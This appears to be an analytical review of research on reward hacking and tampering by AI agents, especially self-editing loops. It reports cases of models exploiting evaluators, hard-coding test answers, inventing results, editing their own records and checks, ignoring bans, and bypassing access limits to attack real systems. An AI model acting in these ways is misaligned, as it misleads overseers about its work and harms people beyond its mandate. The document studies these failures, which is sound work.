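Sakana AI ran into an evaluator bug of this kind in February 2025, with a system that writes GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate operations from the PyTorch library into CUDA and then repeatedly rewrite the kernels to make them faster. They reported speedups of up to 381 times and released about 30,000 kernels in what they called a verified dataset.

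Others could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement from the company that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the check for correct kernel output in a number of cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) attributes the same sentence to a Twitter user who had examined the kernels. An outsider may well have noticed the problem first, but the wording appears to be the company's.

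A kernel that avoids the correctness check can skip the work and still pass. This makes it very fast, so a loop that ranks passing kernels by speed will put it at the top. The phrase "had found" could mean that a model searched for a flaw in the evaluator, or that one of thousands of kernels happened to read memory it shouldn't have, but selection would keep the kernel in either case.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* includes a kernel that ran 112 times faster than the original as soon as a model had translated it, although the translation prompt hadn't explicitly asked for a faster program. The task was to apply a convolution, normalize the results in groups, and take their average. Normalization shifts each group so that its average is zero, so with the usual starting settings the final answer is zero whatever the input. A program can therefore skip nearly all the work and still be right. If this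 kernel did so, the model may only have simplified the mathematics, and the mistake was choosing a task with a constant answer.

Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, published a stricter benchmark and a revised version of the system. On 200 tasks from the old benchmark, KernelBench, the new version's average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 without the tasks that had known loopholes. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. These figures suggest that loopholes could account for most of the apparent gain on this benchmark, but they don't correct the February results, because the models and the system had changed.

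The revised system could also spread an exploit from one kernel to others. Its prompts include up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest. A kernel that passed by exploiting a loophole would probably be the fastest, so it would appear last, as the best example for the model to learn from. A model that then used the same loophole might only be copying what looked like good practice.

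The AI CUDA Engineer's kernels show how much of a reported gain can come from a search finding faults in the test. They aren't evidence about self-modification, because the system doesn't edit its own scaffold.

### When search drops an honest program

A stricter check can remove known loopholes, but any set of visible tests leaves something out. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when coding agents work toward such tests for a long time. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a program that reads JSON data to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

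Their measure of reward hacking is the gap

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. A program that meets the whole specification should pass both sets and have a gap of zero.

The clearest example came from a task to write a C compiler. During the search, the agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line lookup table of results it had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method, AIDE, kept candidates with high visible scores, so it selected the table over the real compiler.

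The table probably didn't arise by chance, because it could only be useful for passing those particular tests. The model therefore contributed to this failure in a way it may not have contributed to the memory exploit. But the loop already had an honest program and dropped it, so the final result made the agent look worse than its earlier work did.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote code for each feature separately and never made the parts work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count this kind of failure in the gap but don't consider it deliberate. The agent could have optimized carelessly, or it may not have been able to build the whole system.

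The gap tended to grow with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. For every tenfold increase in size, the gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 points. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Longer searches didn't reliably help either, and the worst gaps between apparent and real success rates often grew as a search went on. In an earlier study of GPU kernels, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, the gap grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. They suggest that most real improvements come early, so the search increasingly finds exploits in later steps.

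Random variation in timing may explain part of this increase. The study counted a kernel as an apparent success if it ran even slightly faster than the original in isolation. With more attempts, at least one is more likely to look slightly faster by chance, and a search for the best score will pick it.

The gap in SpecBench has a similar problem, because it can also measure unfinished work. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision and without SpecBench's tests. The compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. The model can't have gamed visible tests that it didn't build against, so the gap doesn't show that it cheated. The developers had relied on another test suite, which contained only valid programs, so the result still shows how a missing kind of test can leave a flaw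 in the product.

Asking the model to check itself for cheating had mixed effects, so it can't replace a score that catches cheating. In the kernel study, a model looked back over the search after each improvement and judged whether it was exploiting the test, and hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. When the same method was used on a set of programming-contest problems, hacking rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

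### An audit of real self-improvement runs

SpecBench's agents write software for other people. Wang and colleagues had language models read the changes that agents made to their own harnesses in published runs.

Each problem the auditor finds gets two labels. One is for the part of the loop where the problem occurs: running a version, evaluating it, selecting versions, recording results, or passing material on to later versions. The other is for the obligation that the edit breaks, of which there are seven:

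- valid measurement
- accurate records
- correct procedure
- respect for access limits
- intact protected files
- correct attribution to sources
- completeness

For example, the edit that overwrites an agent's accuracy with 1.0 falls under recording and breaks the obligation to keep accurate records.

Real changes aren't labeled to show which edits are tampering, so Wang and colleagues first tested their auditors on cases with known answers. They took recorded changes from three systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Each pair had a tampering edit and a harmless one, at the same place in the code and with the same apparent purpose. Because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both, an auditor couldn't score well just by recognizing its style.

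When Wang and colleagues pointed to particular lines and asked whether those lines were tampering, the best auditor, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4% of the time. Finding tampering in a long change was harder. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the inserted tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% but wrongly flagged 9.3% and cost about 30 times as much. Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real runs.

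The audit covered five systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine; Hyperagents; ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents; AFlow, which searches for better workflows; and ScientistOne, which doesn't evolve its own harness but whose agents edit the workspace in which they do research.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
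|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These rates are far above the 0.42% from the sandbox experiment, but the two can't be compared because Zelikman and colleagues searched short programs for two pieces of text, while Luna read whole changes and looked for many kinds of problem. The audit also covered only the systems' main runs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate probably doesn't include the marker experiment.

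### How many of the findings are real

One iteration can contain many edits, which gives the auditor many chances to be wrong. If Luna wrongly flags 6.3% of harmless edits, independently of one another, the chance that it flags at least one of ten is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 ≈ 48%

With 15 harmless edits, the chance is 62%, almost the rate Wang and colleagues report for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On these assumptions, a run with no tampering could look about as bad as the real one.

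The error rate on ordinary edits is probably much lower, because Wang and colleagues built the harmless edits to resemble tampering and put them where tampering would occur. Most real edits, such as letting a tool show a range of lines, look nothing like tampering. The same auditor flagged fewer than one in five AFlow iterations, so it doesn't flag almost every change, though the lower rate may be because AFlow's changes are smaller.

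After correcting for missed tampering and false alarms, the estimated number of real cases depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and the number of edits per iteration. Suppose that each Darwin Gödel Machine iteration contained ten edits and that Luna caught 74.9% of real tampering. The 1.18 findings per iteration would then correspond to about 0.8 real cases if Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits, or about 1.5 if it wrongly flagged 1%. With 19 edits per iteration and a 6.3% false-alarm rate, false alarms alone could account for all of the findings.

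Wang and colleagues manually inspected a sample of Luna's findings from the real runs, which is the right way to find out how many are correct. The main paper doesn't give the share that was correct, and that number would be more useful than any of these estimates.

The labels don't depend on the model's intent, so even a correct finding reveals little about its motives. They also don't depend on whether the edit helped the new version. Leaving a required field out of a record can count as tampering, just as inventing a score does. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of findings concerned recording, the largest group, and the most commonly broken obligations were accurate records and completeness. Some of these edits may have been attempts to tidy the logs, like the edit that removed the markers.

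In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. The official scorer in that system lies outside the code that the agent may edit, so many of these findings presumably involve evaluation code that the agents wrote for their own use, such as a tool for comparing versions. A fault in that code could mislead later versions about which changes had worked, without changing any official score.

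The labels are also uncertain. In the test with inserted edits, Luna named the right part of the loop in only 40.2% of tampering cases and the right obligation in 46.0%, counting missed cases as wrong. The audit is therefore better evidence that integrity problems are common in these runs than of what kind they are.

### What later versions inherit

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestors of each run's best agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, some problems from the first ten iterations were still there at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. The final best agents had an average of 3.5 findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents.

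Tampering did not necessarily help these agents win. Descendants also inherit neutral edits, and a harmful edit can survive if it arrives together with something useful, which biologists call hitchhiking when it happens to genes. At 1.18 findings per iteration, three average edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine would bring about 3.5 findings into a lineage even if the findings had no effect on selection. In Hyperagents, five or six average edits would bring in about as many.

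If the winning lineages were longer than that, the loop or later rewrites must have removed some of the problems. If they were shorter, the winners had more than their share of problems. To find out, one could compare findings per edit among the winner's ancestors with findings per edit among versions that left no descendants. Wang and colleagues don't report this, though they seem to have most of the data.

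Bad edits can also survive because the loop relies on old scores. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small programs that decide whether an agent may perform an action. The original program checks permission every time. A language model then edits it to make it more efficient, for instance by saving the answer and checking again only when the access token's version number changes. This edit passes all the tests and is a sensible optimization.

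The researchers then made permission also depend on a grant from elsewhere, which someone could withdraw without changing the token's version number. The more efficient program kept acting on its saved answer after it had lost permission, while the original program remained correct.

A test of whether the loop would recover used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and calculating scores, together with OpenEvolve, an open-source search system. In 22 of 48 runs, the loop still chose an unsafe program after 100 iterations, even though the archive in each of those runs already contained a correct one. The unsafe program still ranked first because the loop used the score it had earned under the old rules.

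When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new rules, the loop chose a correct program in all 48 runs. In a matched comparison of 60 edits, updating the scores reduced unsafe results on the original tests from 22 to zero. Three of the 48 programs were still unsafe on separate tests with new combinations of events, so retesting could remove only the failures that the tests covered.

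A second rule kept unsafe programs running even after tests had caught them. Some loops keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails, even when the current program has failed too. In a test where the permission rules stayed the same, the researchers gave 42 unsafe programs written by three other models to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to repair. In six cases with GPT and eight with Sonnet, none of the proposals passed. The usual rule left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while a rule that went back to the original program restored safety in all of them.

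The program the models edited also mattered. After six rounds of repair by the three original models, 14 of the 42 programs were still unsafe when the models kept editing the failed version, compared with only one when they started again from the original program. The models had the same information about the failure in both conditions. A lineage can therefore be hard to repair simply because each attempt starts from code that contains the wrong assumption.

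In the experiments where the rules changed, the more efficient programs had passed every test when the models wrote them. They became unsafe only later, and the loop didn't check them again, so these failures aren't evidence that the models tend to loosen limits. The 42 failed programs are different because the models' own edits had broken working programs under unchanged rules. In one recorded case, a program kept publishing after a user had withdrawn consent because it reused a saved permission that still looked valid. A plain mistake or careless optimization could explain such an edit.

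The models differed in how well their programs handled the rule change. All 22 failures that persisted for 100 iterations came from runs with GPT, not Sonnet. In a related experiment on the same two tasks, 22 of 24 GPT programs became unsafe after the rule change, while Sonnet's programs tended to reject work that was still permitted and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. GPT may have been more willing to skip checks that looked unnecessary, but it may also have been better at finding savings. On a task based on the authorization library Casbin, some of Sonnet's unsafe programs persisted too.

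### A loop in which reward hacking fell

Selection can also weed out bad edits, as in Weco AI's AIDE², which selects rewritten research agents by their grade on withheld data. About a quarter of the rewrites that it graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the score the agents could see. If the loop had selected on that visible score, it might have accepted many of them, though some probably scored higher only by chance.

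Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether the evolved agents had become less prone to reward hacking. They used GPU kernel tasks, which had played no part in selection. The agents tried to make each kernel faster in isolation, and the researchers put the result into the training code of a real neural network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of that speedup in real training.

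There were 38 cases, each pairing a kernel with one of three types of network. The original agent reward hacked in 55% of them, the best agent from the first half of the run in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. Weco's human-built agent did so in 39%. All the agents used Gemini 3 Flash, so the difference must come from the scaffold or from chance. If it comes from the scaffold, an agent's rate of reward hacking isn't a fixed property of the model.

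The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 cases. The final agent beat the human-built one by only three cases, too few to show a real difference. The fall from 21 to 12 is better evidence, but its strength depends on how many individual cases changed. If only nine changed, all for the better, a simple sign test gives p ≈ 0.004. If as many changed in each direction as the totals allow, p is about 0.16. The cases are also not fully independent, because the same kernel could appear with more than one network.

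The rate could also fall because more kernels failed to get faster. A kernel that gains no speed in isolation can't count as hacking, so an agent that never sped up a kernel would have a rate of zero. The evolved agents did well on other tasks, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but the published rates don't separate kernels with real speedups from kernels with none.

If the improvement is real, a sentence in the prompt may explain part of it. Every request for code that the final agent sends to the model includes a reminder that a hidden test will determine the score and that the model should prefer robust, general solutions. That comes close to telling the model not to reward hack. A similarly plain instruction apparently stopped the AI Scientist from inventing results. Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which edits caused the fall, and they didn't test the agent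 without the reminder.

The final agent also has a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions with suspiciously high scores. When the researchers replayed the agent's earlier choices, they found that the rule had never changed which solution it picked. They could therefore rule it out as a cause of more honest behavior, though someone reading only the code might have given it credit.

The reminder probably survived because it helped the agent get a higher grade. Solutions that only look good on the visible score do poorly on withheld data, so advice against them raises a grade based on that data. In SpecBench, by contrast, a search guided by visible tests replaced a working compiler with a table of answers. Both loops used frozen models and kept what scored well. A loop can therefore weed out reward hacking even if the model has no preference for honesty, provided that hacking lowers the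 score the loop selects on.

The same explanation applies to AIDE²'s repair of the scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the crash discarded every result, so there was nothing to exploit, and fixing the script recovered points for the cases that had passed. An agent seeking only a higher score would be as likely to make that repair as an honest one.

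The edit is also close to what Wang and colleagues look for, since an agent's code changed how its own evaluation ran. An auditor might accept the edit because it made the score more accurate, but the agent had the same incentive to make it as to inflate the score. A bug that gave the agent too many points would be a better test, because fixing it would lower the agent's score.

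## What the underlying models do outside self-editing loops

A self-editing loop can make a rare edit common, but it can't change the weights of a frozen model. If a loop keeps producing edits that raise the score by cheating, either the model already tended to propose them or the tendency came from the model and scaffold together. Researchers have tested models on ordinary tasks, with no archive of versions and no selection between them. If the models still cheat on these tasks, the loop can't fully explain the cheating.

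These results don't transfer exactly to self-editing loops. Cheating on one task usually affects only that task, whereas later versions of a self-editing agent can inherit a tampered harness, as Wang and colleagues point out. The scaffold also affects how often a model cheats, since reward hacking fell in AIDE² while the model stayed the same. But when several models work in the same scaffold on the same tasks, large differences in their behavior have to come from the models.

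### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek tasks a data engineer might do, such as cleaning event logs, speeding up a program or rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each model had a terminal, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes per task, in a sandbox without network access. The system prompt specified where to find the task and where to write the output, and didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

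Every task could be solved without an exploit. A program outside the sandbox graded the output, and a separate set of rules searched the record of the model's actions for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

The exploit rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8% for OpenAI's o3, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. So some models cheat even without a self-editing loop, though definitions of cheating vary widely.

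In one case, o3 had to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log. It listed the folder's contents, found a file made for the grader that already contained the IDs, and copied them. This took two steps instead of about eight. The task instructions didn't forbid using that file, and a human engineer who found an index next to a huge log would probably use it too.

In another case, R1-Zero was asked to train a small machine-learning model and report its performance. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results. This doesn't look like a misunderstanding of the task.

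Of the exploits, 24% involved using information that wasn't meant to be part of the task, as o3's did. Another 31% involved skipping or faking required steps, as R1-Zero's did. The overall rates therefore include some behavior that many people would consider reasonable.

R1-Zero's reasoning described its choice as prioritizing a valid submission when time was short. Models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, and in the published examples they described the exploit as ordinary efficiency. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for disabling a sandbox in the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment. This looks more like careless optimization than concealment, but a model's written reasoning can omit what led to an action, and the other 28% of exploits had no stated justification.

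### When the honest route gets longer

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more misleading files. The available exploits stayed the same, but an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12.

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing individually, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance. A model that scores 0% on the standard tasks may therefore still be prone to exploits that those tasks don't bring out.

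Cheating rates also rose when Thaman chained together as many as seven tasks. Some of the increase comes from counting each chain as one observation, however many steps it has. If a model had an independent 2% chance of cheating on each step, it would cheat at least once in 4% of two-step chains and 13% of seven-step chains.

But the rate jumped at the fifth step, where the grader first tests the work on data or criteria that the model can't see. Thaman attributes the jump to shortcuts becoming more attractive when a model can no longer check its own work. The fifth step also asks for something harder, such as a program that works within a strict memory limit, which may have contributed.

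### Where the models differ

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and learned from the same initial data. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. V3 exploited the benchmark in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

Thaman's confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 observations per model, which would mean roughly two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, a large difference. The breakdown by task type is less trustworthy. It isn't clear how V3's reported rates of 0.4% to 0.8% could arise, because with about 70 observations for each of the four types, a single exploit would give a rate above 1%.

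Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat. But R1-Zero also didn't get the training on good answers that may have taught V3 what people expect from an assistant. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning from the rest of the training. Both models had the same prompt, tools and tasks, so the difference in their behavior must come from their weights.

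OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while the company's reasoning models, which rely much more on reinforcement learning, ranged from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. Thaman notes that METR, an organization that tests AI models, had already reported reward hacking by o3 in 2025.

Thaman's list includes two models used in the Darwin Gödel Machine. o1, which diagnosed problems and suggested changes, had an exploit rate of 6.8%, compared with 0.6% for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the code. Tampering was one of o1's two main kinds of exploit. This makes it a little more plausible that o1 proposed replacing the markers that the researchers had told the system to leave alone. However, the tasks were quite different, and o1's actual suggestion would be much better evidence.

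In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. Nearly all the models they compared did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones and so had larger reward hacking gaps. However, the gap also includes unfinished work, which weaker models probably leave more often. Thaman's rules detect particular actions, such as editing a protected file, so they are a better guide to what a model is inclined to do.

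### How training can spread a local cheat

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on milder forms of gaming. The models sometimes went on to edit the code that computed their own reward, so the gaming they had learned apparently spread to a new setting.

An experiment by Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, helps explain how this might happen. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. A genuine solution would fail these tests, but a program could pass by exiting before they ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

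Their training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. In its standard form, it turns each attempt's reward r_i into an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one attempt in eight exits early and gets a reward of 1, while the seven honest attempts get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest attempt about −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare cheat. In the runs where the model found a cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end of training, which lasted only 24 steps.

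This resembles a self-editing loop that keeps its highest-scoring version, except that the change is in the model's weights. The habit could therefore persist if someone later put the model in a new scaffold.

This might teach the model to exit early from this kind of test, to do whatever gets a program accepted, or to behave more generally like an assistant that breaks rules. All three would earn the same reward during training, so researchers can tell them apart only by observing the model in other settings.

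In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that the effect could be very broad. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable flaws, taken from the company's own training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to bad behavior in unrelated situations.

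The link between cheating on tests and resisting oversight is worrying for self-editing agents. It would mean that training that rewards an agent for seeking higher scores could also strengthen its tendency to loosen its own limits, and vice versa.

Jose and Stastny found the same link in Llama. In one of their tests, the model is in a company that is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop the plan. In another, the model can gain a larger role by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a colleague. They combined the results of these tests with scores from a wider set of scenarios. On a scale where 1 is the most misaligned, the models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 over five training runs. Misalignment didn't rise in this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

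Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got much less consistent results with four other open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but their wider misbehavior varied. Two training runs of the same seven-billion-parameter Olmo model differed only in their random seed, but one version framed a colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%. Neither version misbehaved more than 10% of the time on the other three reported tests. Misalignment in the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly rose in the main experiment and fell in a variation of it.

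Models also differ in how far the cheating itself spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models cheated more on the new exploits only when asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so even when not asked. Qwen seems to have learned how to cheat without becoming more inclined to do it. GPT-OSS did become more inclined to cheat, but the largest GPT-OSS model showed little wider misbehavior in the separate study by Golechha and colleagues. Together, the results suggest that a general habit of score-seeking can develop without much hostility to oversight.

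### Permission and prohibition

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that they could limit the damage by adding a sentence to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but didn't become broadly misaligned. When Jose and Stastny tried this technique, known as inoculation prompting, their cheating models scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

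The model does the same things for the same reward in both cases, and the usual explanation for the different results is that permission changes what the cheating means. If the prompt allows cheating, an obedient assistant could do it too, so the reward doesn't have to strengthen a tendency to break rules. If this is right, two models could write the same exploit thousands of times and develop different dispositions. A tampered scaffold would then be poor evidence of a model's wider character, unless we also knew what the model had learned to associate with that kind of edit.

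Inoculation prompting doesn't always work. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models, according to Jose and Stastny. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that it may be hard to predict which prompts will work.

Jose and Stastny then tried giving permission in advance. They first trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably and defended this view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than the models that had never seen the documents.

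All four runs with documents came out worse than all five without them. If the documents made no difference, the chance of this result would be one in 126. So a model can seem to sincerely approve of reward hacking and still change for the worse when it learns to do it.

An explicit ban can also fail. In one experiment, Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings. Training rewarded the models for passing the tests and did not penalize them for ignoring the instruction.

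This could help explain why a plain warning sometimes has so little effect. A model that has often earned a reward by ignoring a rule may learn to treat such rules as unimportant. But nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-4 before it ignored the sandbox warning, or to the models in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Recent models and real restrictions

The training experiments used either open models well behind the current frontier or Anthropic's own models from 2025 and earlier, and the newest models in Thaman's benchmark also date from 2025. Some of the most detailed evidence about more recent systems comes from incidents their developers investigated.

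Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or got around limits in one of its own tools. The company says the cases had minimal impact. No self-editing loop had selected these actions, and Claude wasn't rewriting its scaffold, but getting around a limit in its own tool is fairly close to what loosening a limit would look like in such a loop. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred.

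More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a setup error let the models reach the real internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

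Most of those transcripts presumably offered no comparable opportunity for such behavior, so a disposition toward it could appear very rarely across all of a model's work and still appear often under the right conditions. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

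For the September assessment, Anthropic also tried to find out why the models had acted as they did. Researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, changed the evidence available to them, and checked whether their behavior changed.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The attack therefore looks like the result of a misunderstanding, though a careless one, since the model had hardly checked its assumption.

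Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that this was false, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its behavior therefore didn't depend on the stated belief as one would expect if that belief had been the reason for it.

An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that the systems it was attacking were real, but in most reruns it continued. Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck, so one well-behaved run isn't much evidence of a good disposition.

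The researchers also questioned the models afterward. The internal model admitted that its reasoning had been biased. Mythos 5 answered inconsistently, and was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. It could evidently recognize the harm when asked, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation. But the question may have prompted a thought that the model didn't have during the task.

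Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts by the models to hide their actions. The models seem to have bypassed limits because those limits obstructed the task, which fits careless optimization much better than future-shaping.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in the training. Biased reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the simple explanation that rewards taught it. More alignment training did reduce it.

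### How much could be misunderstanding

A skeptic could argue that many of these models misread what people wanted. Thaman's prompt didn't prohibit anything. Opus 4.7 became more careful when it saw signs that an attack was unauthorized, and a plain instruction reportedly stopped the AI Scientist from inventing results. If a clear instruction is enough to stop a behavior, there may be no need to assume the model was inclined to break rules.

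The training experiments are open to a similar objection. Jose and Stastny gave Llama problems it couldn't solve honestly and hints about how to cheat. A model might reasonably infer that the researchers wanted it to use the hints. If one sentence of permission can prevent most of the wider misbehavior, the models must be quite sensitive to what they infer people are asking for.

This argument works well for o3's use of the grader's file and for Opus 4.7. It works less well for R1-Zero's empty file, for the models that learned to use exploits despite an explicit ban, and for Mythos 5, which behaved much the same after the researchers corrected part of its apparent misunderstanding.

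Misunderstanding also doesn't easily explain the results on Thaman's harder tasks. The easy and hard versions had the same system prompt and the same exploits, so a model that had merely misunderstood what was allowed should have cheated about as often on both. The extra decoys and stricter requirements in the hard versions may have caused some additional confusion. But all 13 models cheated more when honest work took longer, and confusion alone wouldn't normally favor the easier route so consistently.

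## What would tell a disposition from careless optimization

Thaman's harder tasks give some evidence about motive because they made honest work take longer without changing the available exploits. The same method could help distinguish the four explanations of a bad scaffold edit: error, score-seeking, limit-loosening and future-shaping. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which investigates several cases of model misbehavior, reports that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, though it can be hard to know what such a change actually altered.

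### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the share of proposals that remove a limit should change when one condition varies and the others stay the same. It covers the model's proposals before any selection. One experiment can test a whole row, so the last column marks how much of each row existing work has tested.

| Change | Error | Score-seeking | Limit-loosening | Future-shaping | Filled so far? |
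|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comment forbids changing the limit and gives the reason | Falls if the model had misunderstood the limit; otherwise stays the same | Falls if the model had overlooked the purpose; stays high if only the score counts | Stays high | Stays high, perhaps with more concealment | Partly: a warning without a reason in scaffold edits; clearer instructions in other tasks |
| Removing the limit brings no gain, or lowers the score | Stays the same | Falls to the rate of ordinary mistakes | Continues, at least if the cost is small | Continues if later versions inherit the edit | Not in scaffold edits; "no gain" in a shutdown experiment |
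| The scoring code becomes visible | Stays the same | Rises, with edits that fit the code's weaknesses | Stays about the same | Edits avoid what the code would catch | Partly: a report without rates from the Darwin Gödel Machine; rates from other coding tasks |
| An honest route to the same score becomes equally easy | Stays the same | Falls | Stays high | Stays high if later versions inherit the edit | Only in other tasks, and not with equally easy routes |
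| The limit binds another program | Stays the same | Stays the same if the gain does | Falls if the tendency concerns the agent's own limits; otherwise stays the same | Falls, unless that program affects later versions | Not in scaffold edits; related tests of how models treat themselves and others |
| A different model uses the same scaffold | Falls with skill | Varies with training | Varies, not necessarily with skill | Appears only in models that can plan for later versions | Yes, in scaffold edits and other tasks |

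Careless optimization has no column of its own because it is a form of score-seeking. The best test for it is to give the model the reason. A model that had overlooked the purpose should mostly stop once it reads the reason. If it carries on, it probably already knew enough, and the purpose made no difference to its behavior.

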